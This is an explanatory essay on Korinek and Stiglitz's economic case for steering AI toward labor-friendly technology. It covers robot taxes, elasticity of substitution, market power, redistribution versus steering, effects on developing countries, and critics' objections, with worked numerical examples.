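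The 2025 version adds a tax on robots that are perfect substitutes for workers. If a robot costs 0.25, no firm will pay a person more than 0.25 for the same work, so a tax of 0.10 per robot raises the wage to 0.35. In an economy with one unit each of human labor and capital, where workers and robots together earn half of output and the tax revenue goes to workers, the tax raises workers' total income from 0.25 to 0.45 and cuts capital owners' income from 1.00 to 0.71. The tax is worthwhile only if the planner gives workers enough weight, and it should never exceed the level at which firms stop buying robots.

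### Why more productive workers may not earn more

It seems natural to favor AI that makes workers more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this can have the opposite effect on their share of income. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital or the reverse:

% change in (capital's pay ÷ labor's pay) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × % change in (capital's productivity ÷ labor's productivity)

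When σ is below 1, capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other, and the fraction in front is negative. Improving capital then raises wages relative to the return on capital. Making each worker twice as productive is like hiring twice as many workers for the same machines, so labor becomes plentiful and the number of machines limits output.

In an example with σ = 0.5, there is one unit each of labor and capital, and each earns 0.25. If workers become twice as productive, output rises by a third but their pay falls to 0.22. If capital becomes twice as productive, workers' pay rises to 0.44. A rise in workers' productivity lowers their pay only if σ is below capital's share of income, which is a stricter condition than the one for a fall in labor's share. If σ is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, a small rise in workers' productivity still raises their pay, but by only about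 a fifth as much in percentage terms.

Most research on the question assumes that σ is below 1, and Korinek and Stiglitz consider that the more plausible case. A planner who wants higher wages should then favor innovations that make capital more productive. Yet their leading example of worker-friendly AI is the intelligent assistant, which they classify as making labor more productive. Even within this model, then, it is too simple to favor AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that whether assistants help workers depends on the elasticity, and suggest, without giving data, that ride-sharing platforms made drivers more productive but reduced their returns. They also warn that assistants may erode skills and leave people mechanically following instructions.

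If buyers won't purchase much more of a good when it gets cheaper, making it more efficiently reduces the number of workers that industry needs. But cheaper food or housing helps poor households even if their wages stay the same. The part of the 2021 draft that covered multiple goods was unfinished, but the 2025 version has a tax formula that counts an innovation's effects on both people's pay and the prices of the goods they buy.

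### Market power

In the basic model, competition leads firms to the most productive technology. In the 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz drop that assumption and let a firm choose how specialized its jobs are. Specialized work is more productive, but a worker whom nobody else can replace can demand higher pay. Workers have less bargaining power if two people can do each job, and none if anyone can. The firm stops specializing when the next gain in output would be smaller than the rise in its wage bill, so it gives up some productivity to keep workers replaceable. A planner who gives workers more weight chooses more specialized jobs.

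This is a stronger argument for steering than the automation result, because a move toward specialized jobs can raise both output and wages. The paper's examples, the conveyor belt and the standard procedures of fast-food kitchens, illustrate the theory but don't establish how much output firms give up this way. Conveyor belts also raised productivity, so a firm might have adopted them even if its workers had no bargaining power.

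The drafts also claim that employers with the power to hold down wages choose technologies that increase that power, but the supporting mathematics is missing. In the equations of both the 2021 and 2025 versions, such an employer still picks the most productive technology. The examples, non-compete clauses and training that is useless at other firms, are mostly about contracts and personnel policy rather than technology.

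Stiglitz (2018), in *The Macroeconomics of AI*, gave another reason why markets may favor labor-saving innovation, which lowers the demand for labor. When wages cannot fall enough for everyone to find work, each firm ignores how its own innovations affect unemployment.

### When redistribution takes over

In the 2025 version, Korinek and Stiglitz consider a case between a government that can transfer income freely and one that cannot transfer it at all. The planner can use taxes and transfers, but they waste some of the money. The planner then both redistributes income and steers technology, and steers more when the tax and benefit system wastes more.

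The automation example shows why. If transfers cost nothing, the government should leave automation at 40% and move 0.085 from owners to workers. Workers would earn the same 0.685 as they do at 30% automation, and owners would keep 0.315 instead of 0.294. If 20 cents of every transferred dollar is lost, steering wastes less than taxes until automation falls to about 35%. The next reduction would also waste 20 cents per dollar, and below that level taxes waste less.

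In the March 2026 version, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the benefit of steering first rises as technology devalues labor, then falls once labor has lost enough of its value. As wages fall, workers need more support, and raising more money through taxes wastes more of it, so higher wages become a better way to help. But steering works through wages, so it can do little when they are close to zero.

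Suppose steering can raise wages by 10 percent. At a wage of $100, the raise is $10, and if a dollar is worth 10 cents more to a worker than to the average person, the distributive gain is $1. At a wage of $50, the raise is only $5, but if that premium has risen to 60 cents, the gain is $3. At a wage of $10, the raise is $1, and even with a premium of 80 cents, the gain is only $0.80. Somewhere between $50 and $10, steering begins to lose its value, and policy should rely more on redistribution.

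The timing of this threshold matters a great deal for AI policy. Steering research has time to work if labor keeps most of its value for decades. But if capable AI makes most labor cheap within a few years, a government that had concentrated on steering might have neglected the transfers people would soon need.

### Jobs people like

Work also gives people status, friends and a sense of purpose. Korinek and Stiglitz include these benefits in each person's well-being and let them vary with the technology. In the 2021 model, firms ignore them because people supply a fixed amount of labor and wages reflect only what they produce. In a real labor market, a pleasant job can attract staff at lower pay, so employers have some reason to consider these benefits. The 2025 version lets people choose how much to work, and its tax formula still includes the quality of jobs.

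Job quality also becomes more important as incomes become more secure. If everyone receives a basic income, an extra dollar of wages matters less, while a dull or humiliating job is as bad as before. In the extreme case of the 2025 model, where labor has no market value, people who dislike working stop and people who enjoy it continue without pay. The planner then chooses technology for its direct effect on people's lives.

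This part of the theory assumes that jobs will keep providing meaning. In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz were less sure. They favored job subsidies over a basic income if work is valuable in itself, but observed that most people find a meaningful life after they retire.

### What they propose

Nobody could apply the tax formula exactly, because it requires knowing how each technology will affect the pay of every group. Korinek and Stiglitz offer it as a guide to the right direction, and their practical proposals are looser:

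- Developers who want to benefit society should consider the effect of their products on wages, as many already do with bias and discrimination.
- Unions and works councils should have a say in which technologies their companies adopt.
- Governments should assess the likely effect on workers when they decide which AI research to fund.
- Governments should tax labor less, or even subsidize it, because high taxes on labor encourage firms to replace it.

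Their 2017 list focused more on ownership and taxes on capital. It included giving workers shares in companies, ending the tax deduction for interest, and taxing carbon, which would encourage firms to save resources instead of labor.

Korinek described the 2025 version for general readers in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*. He added the option of a targeted tax on technologies that purely replace labor, and argued that steering would allow time to build other sources of income. These could include public stakes in AI companies, dividends from technological progress, and what he calls a Seed Universal Income, a payment to everyone that would grow automatically with non-labor income. Starting these early makes sense if nobody knows when the threshold will arrive, since a payment tied to non-labor income would stay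 small as long as labor kept its value.

The more fundamental an invention is, the harder it is to predict whether it will harm workers. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that inventors may know more about these effects than officials do, and that a government could commit in advance to tax or subsidize an innovation once its effects are clear. Inventors who expected the tax would then have a reason to use what they know. The threat works only if inventors believe that a future government will carry it out, and by then the companies that own a successful technology may be rich enough to lobby against the tax.

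## Which earlier ideas the AI work uses, and what critics of steering dispute

The basic steering model does not include learning by doing, knowledge spillovers or localized technical change. Stiglitz nevertheless presents his views on AI as a product of his earlier research. The citations in his papers and talks show which parts of that research he and Korinek used.

### What the papers cite

Korinek and Stiglitz draw most clearly on *Lectures on Public Economics*, a textbook Stiglitz published with Atkinson in 1980. In the August 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz write that their model builds on it. The book's method is to find the best policy for a government that knows people and firms will respond in their own interest. Korinek and Stiglitz use the constrained planner to apply this method to technology. In GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, a public conversation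 from 2021, Korinek said economists often call the textbook the "Bible of Public Finance".

In *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures*, Stiglitz also extended his tax work with Atkinson to policies that, like steering, change what people earn before tax.

The 2021 draft also cites *Creating a Learning Society*, but only in a list of recent accounts of technical progress. It credits Kennedy, Samuelson and Acemoglu with the idea that economic forces determine the direction of progress. Its references omit the 1969 paper, so Atkinson's influence on this draft comes through tax theory, not localized technical change.

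The 1969 paper does appear elsewhere in the AI work. In his 2018 slides, Stiglitz wrote that the analysis of AI could be embedded in a model of localized change. But in the slides' equations, progress makes all labor or all capital more productive, which is the kind of general progress he and Atkinson had questioned. He used the localized idea only once, to remark that a period of low interest rates can have lasting effects. Cheap borrowing encourages firms to use machines, and what they learn from using them remains after interest rates rise.

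The slides also draw on the 2014 book. In later slides for a Princeton talk, *Industrial Policies*, Stiglitz (2025) cites the book for the view that markets can choose the wrong direction of innovation, such as saving unskilled labor when they should be saving the planet. This view is close to the argument for steering AI. Stiglitz counts the choice of technique as industrial policy, so steering AI qualifies too.

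A resemblance to earlier work is weaker evidence of influence than a citation. Acemoglu observes that later researchers often reached the 1969 article's insights without building on it directly.

### Inefficient markets and unequal ones

In the learning-society argument, markets choose the wrong technology because firms ignore what others learn from them, whereas in the basic steering model markets choose the most productive technology but leave some people poor.

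| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning case: gain to the firm that chooses | 100 | 95 |
| Learning case: gain to other firms | 0 | 10 |
| Steering case: owners' income | 60 | 45 |
| Steering case: workers' income | 40 | 53 |

The market chooses A in both cases. In the learning case, B is worth 105 in total, so the government should encourage it regardless of how well it can redistribute. In the steering case, B is worth only 98. A government that cannot redistribute may still prefer B, because workers earn 13 more than under A. But if transfers cost nothing, the government should keep A and move 14 from owners to workers. Workers then have 54 and owners 46, so both groups are better off than under B.

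The learning argument doesn't inherently favor workers. If firms learned more by replacing employees with AI than by assisting them, and other firms could use that knowledge, Greenwald and Stiglitz's subsidy formula would favor replacement. Someone who wants to steer AI in workers' favor therefore can't assume that the learning argument strengthens their case.

Stiglitz's argument about unemployment comes closer to joining them. It draws on Stiglitz (2014), in *Unemployment and Innovation*, which he describes as part of his broader work with Greenwald. Employers in this model pay efficiency wages, meaning wages high enough to keep staff motivated, so some people remain unemployed. Firms choose between making labor more productive and making capital more productive. At the market's choice, the direct effects of a small change cancel out, and what remains is

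% change in output = labor's share of income × % change in employment

If labor receives 60% of income and a step toward more productive labor reduces employment by 0.5%, output falls by 0.3%. No firm takes this loss into account. Reversing the step would raise output, so there is a case for intervention even if redistribution costs nothing. This case depends on labor and capital being hard to substitute for each other. If they are easy to substitute, more productive labor raises employment, and firms do too little to make labor more productive.

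### Where the learning argument returns

The earlier work matters most in the research on poor countries. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, consider a country that owns only labor and exports simple manufactured goods. Richer countries combine that labor with their capital, and world output is

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labor and α is the share of income that capital receives. Labor-saving AI raises α. If K is 2, L is 1 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5, output grows by 7% but labor's income falls by 11%. Many of the winners live abroad, and no global system exists to make them pay.

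Wages may recover as owners use their higher profits to buy more capital. But this can fail if the gains go to owners of another scarce input, such as land or minerals. Falling wages should also give inventors less reason to save labor, though Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this correction stops working when wages reach subsistence.

Poor countries have little influence over which technologies rich countries invent, but they can influence which ones their own firms adopt. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the 1969 paper in making this point. A firm that imports a technology adapts it to local conditions and learns by using it, but other firms may share the benefit without paying. Each firm therefore has too little reason to consider what the country would learn from the technology it chooses. The argument for steering invention thus also applies to adoption, which Korinek and Stiglitz note has long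 been a concern of industrial policy.

Cheap labor also gave poor countries a way into manufacturing. In his 2025 slides, Stiglitz says that growth led by manufactured exports will no longer work for them, partly because factories need fewer workers. The 2006 infant-economy model implies that these countries would lose both export income and a source of skills for the rest of the economy. He suggests turning to services and agriculture, with public advisers who bring knowledge to small producers.

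Those countries also need access to what others know. In the 2021 conversation hosted by GovAI, Stiglitz worried that companies now do much of the research in AI and keep the results to themselves, whereas universities used to be at the center of innovation. This is nearly the reverse of the coffee farmer's problem, because the companies have a strong incentive to learn but few others benefit.

In a 2025 paper on AI and the supply of reliable information, Stiglitz and Maxim Ventura-Bolet examine a case closer to the farmer's. Accurate reporting benefits many people who don't pay for it, and AI can make that reporting harder to fund if readers get answers without visiting the publisher. The remedy concerns who pays for information and does not require AI to favor workers.

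### Can anyone predict which innovations will help workers?

A government that steers AI has to know which direction to choose, and the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, doubts that any government can know this. Its paper *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* points out that even inventors misjudge their inventions. Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, was still looking for medical uses for it in 1964.

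The essay then considers "so-so" technologies, which seem the easiest to condemn. They replace workers but save too little money to create jobs elsewhere, as with self-checkout machines in supermarkets. To identify one in advance, officials would have to predict whether employees will use a tool or lose their tasks to it, and how it will affect productivity and employment at suppliers and customers. Even a correct prediction might not be enough, because a so-so technology can lead to a much better one. Mechanical telephone switches put many operators out of work, but they led to the digital switches on which modern telecommunications depends.

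One of Korinek and Stiglitz's own examples shows how hard it is to classify a technology by its effect on workers. The 2021 draft presents navigation systems as friendly to labor because they let people who don't know a city work as drivers. But the same systems make an experienced driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable, so whether they help depends on the worker.

Korinek and Stiglitz concede the difficulty, but reply that people have a sense of who will gain or lose from a great deal of innovation. Some of their proposals, such as lower taxes on labor, also don't require a forecast about any particular invention. The critics' objection is much stronger against a tax on a specific kind of AI.

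Officials' forecasts must be more accurate if steering also prevents later inventions. Suppose a modest tax brings a distributive gain of 10 if officials choose the right direction and a loss of 10 if they choose the wrong one, and reduces output by 1 either way. The policy is worthwhile on average if officials are right more than 55% of the time. If it also prevents later inventions worth 5, they must be right more than 80% of the time. Korinek and Stiglitz's model supports the assumption that the output loss is small, but it does not include later inventions, so it cannot answer the critics' worry about them.

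The two sides are closer on research funding than they seem. The Economic Innovation Group accepts that public grants have shaped technology, but argues that steering AI is crucially different because no official who reviews a grant application considers its effect on the demand for labor. Korinek and Stiglitz see that omission as the problem and want officials to consider the effect on labor demand.

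The Economic Innovation Group adds that even well-informed regulators might serve the wrong interests, because a few large AI companies know far more about the technology than the government does and could shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu takes a position between the two sides. He assumes that companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that the market can systematically distort the direction of their experiments. On that view, a government could correct the bias in incentives and let companies and scientists choose the projects, but it would still have to know which way the bias runs.

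Researchers could test how well anyone predicts these effects by asking developers, officials and independent economists to record their forecasts for pay and hiring before companies adopt a set of AI tools. They could then compare those forecasts with the results as different firms adopt the tools at different times. The test would need to cover suppliers and customers as well as the adopting firms, or it would miss the jobs that critics say officials overlook. Learning which later inventions a tool had made possible would still take many years.

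### Is it better to let AI spread and compensate the losers?

Even good forecasts would not justify steering if compensating the losers cost less. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) calculates the tax needed for compensation in a model where AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others'. Total output grows, so those who gain can cover the losses and still be better off.

The size of the tax depends on how many workers gain and how many lose. Suppose 100 workers each earn 100, and AI raises the pay of 60 of them to 130 and cuts the pay of the other 40 to 85. Restoring the losers' income would take 600, or a 7.7% tax on the winners' pay, and the winners would keep 120 each. If only 40 workers gained and 60 lost, the tax would have to be 17.3%, and the winners would keep about 108 each. Everyone would still be at least as well off as before, as long as the tax did not discourage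 much work.

Another argument for letting AI spread is that it has benefits outside the labor market. The Economic Innovation Group notes that AI already improves cancer screening and helps reduce newborn deaths in developing countries. A policy that slowed these uses would harm patients, who may be poorer than the workers it protected. The group prefers measures that help displaced workers and would be useful whether or not AI disrupts the labor market.

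It draws on research by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the telephone operators. Operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working years later, and those who found new jobs often earned less. Younger women who would once have become operators found other work without a significant fall in wages. This is good evidence that a labor market can absorb the loss of a common occupation, but it concerns only one occupation, and AI may affect many at once. The research also shows how badly existing workers can fare when nobody compensates them.

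In the conversation with Korinek, Stiglitz said that taxes could leave everyone better off in many cases, but that this was a matter of politics. He doubts it will happen because, according to his 2018 slides, technology that enriches the owners of capital also gives them more power to resist redistribution. If so, by the time a government tries to compensate workers, those owners may be too powerful to tax. Steering raises wages directly, so workers do not depend on a vote for transfers every year.

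This is a serious objection to relying on compensation, but the same owners can lobby against steering. Steering has a political advantage only if governments can introduce it before those owners become powerful, or if voters defend higher wages more firmly than they defend transfers.

The choice between steering AI and compensating workers depends partly on how much of each dollar taxes and steering waste, which economists can estimate. It also depends on how much of their losses workers recover. The case for compensation would be strong if governments had replaced most of the income that workers lost to earlier technologies, but weak if they had usually replaced little, even though a small tax could have covered the losses. The case for steering is clearer for workers in poor countries, because transfers from abroad are so limited. But a rich country that steers AI to protect its own workers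 has no particular reason to help workers in poor countries either.

### If paths persist, so do mistakes

Localized learning seems to favor early action. Suppose an AI system that assists employees and one that replaces them cost the same today. Firms adopt the one that replaces employees, and experience cuts its cost by 5% a year while the other system's cost stays the same. The subsidy needed to make the assisting system competitive again would grow from 5% of its cost after one year to 40% after ten.

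The same arithmetic applies to a government's mistakes. If officials support the wrong system for ten years, the better one will need the 40% subsidy. None of the works on steering AI compares these two effects, but the 1969 idea implies that persistence raises the cost of a wrong choice, whoever makes it. The idea does not show whether officials or markets are more likely to be wrong.

Earlier policies have already influenced the market, so leaving it alone does not avoid the problem. If Stiglitz is right about low interest rates, firms may now have more experience with labor-saving methods than they would have had under neutral policy. Reversing that bias might require active support for other methods, even after interest rates are no longer low.

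In *Transition to Green Technology along the Supply Chain*, Aghion, Barrage and colleagues (2025) studied hydrogen in heavy transport and found both dangers in one model. In their model, an economy without industrial policy could get stuck with the wrong technology, even with a carbon tax. But too much investment in the wrong branch of the supply chain could also derail the whole transition to clean energy.

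Persistence also weakens Korinek and Stiglitz's suggestion that governments tax or subsidize an innovation once its effects are clear. By then, a harmful technology may be far ahead of the alternatives, and the tax needed to offset that lead would be much larger.

Urgency alone does not tell a government what to do. Many economists signed a statement called *We Must Act Now*, which warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and calls for institutions to steer it. David Henderson, in *This Is Something*, answered with a line from the British comedy *Yes Minister*: "Something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it."

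A government that is unsure which system is better could pay for enough use of both to stop either from falling far behind. In the example, this would keep the later subsidy small while researchers measured the effects on wages. The trials would have to be large enough for firms to learn from them. If knowledge passes between AI systems as easily as Donald found it does between energy technologies, the neglected system would improve anyway, and the government could wait longer.
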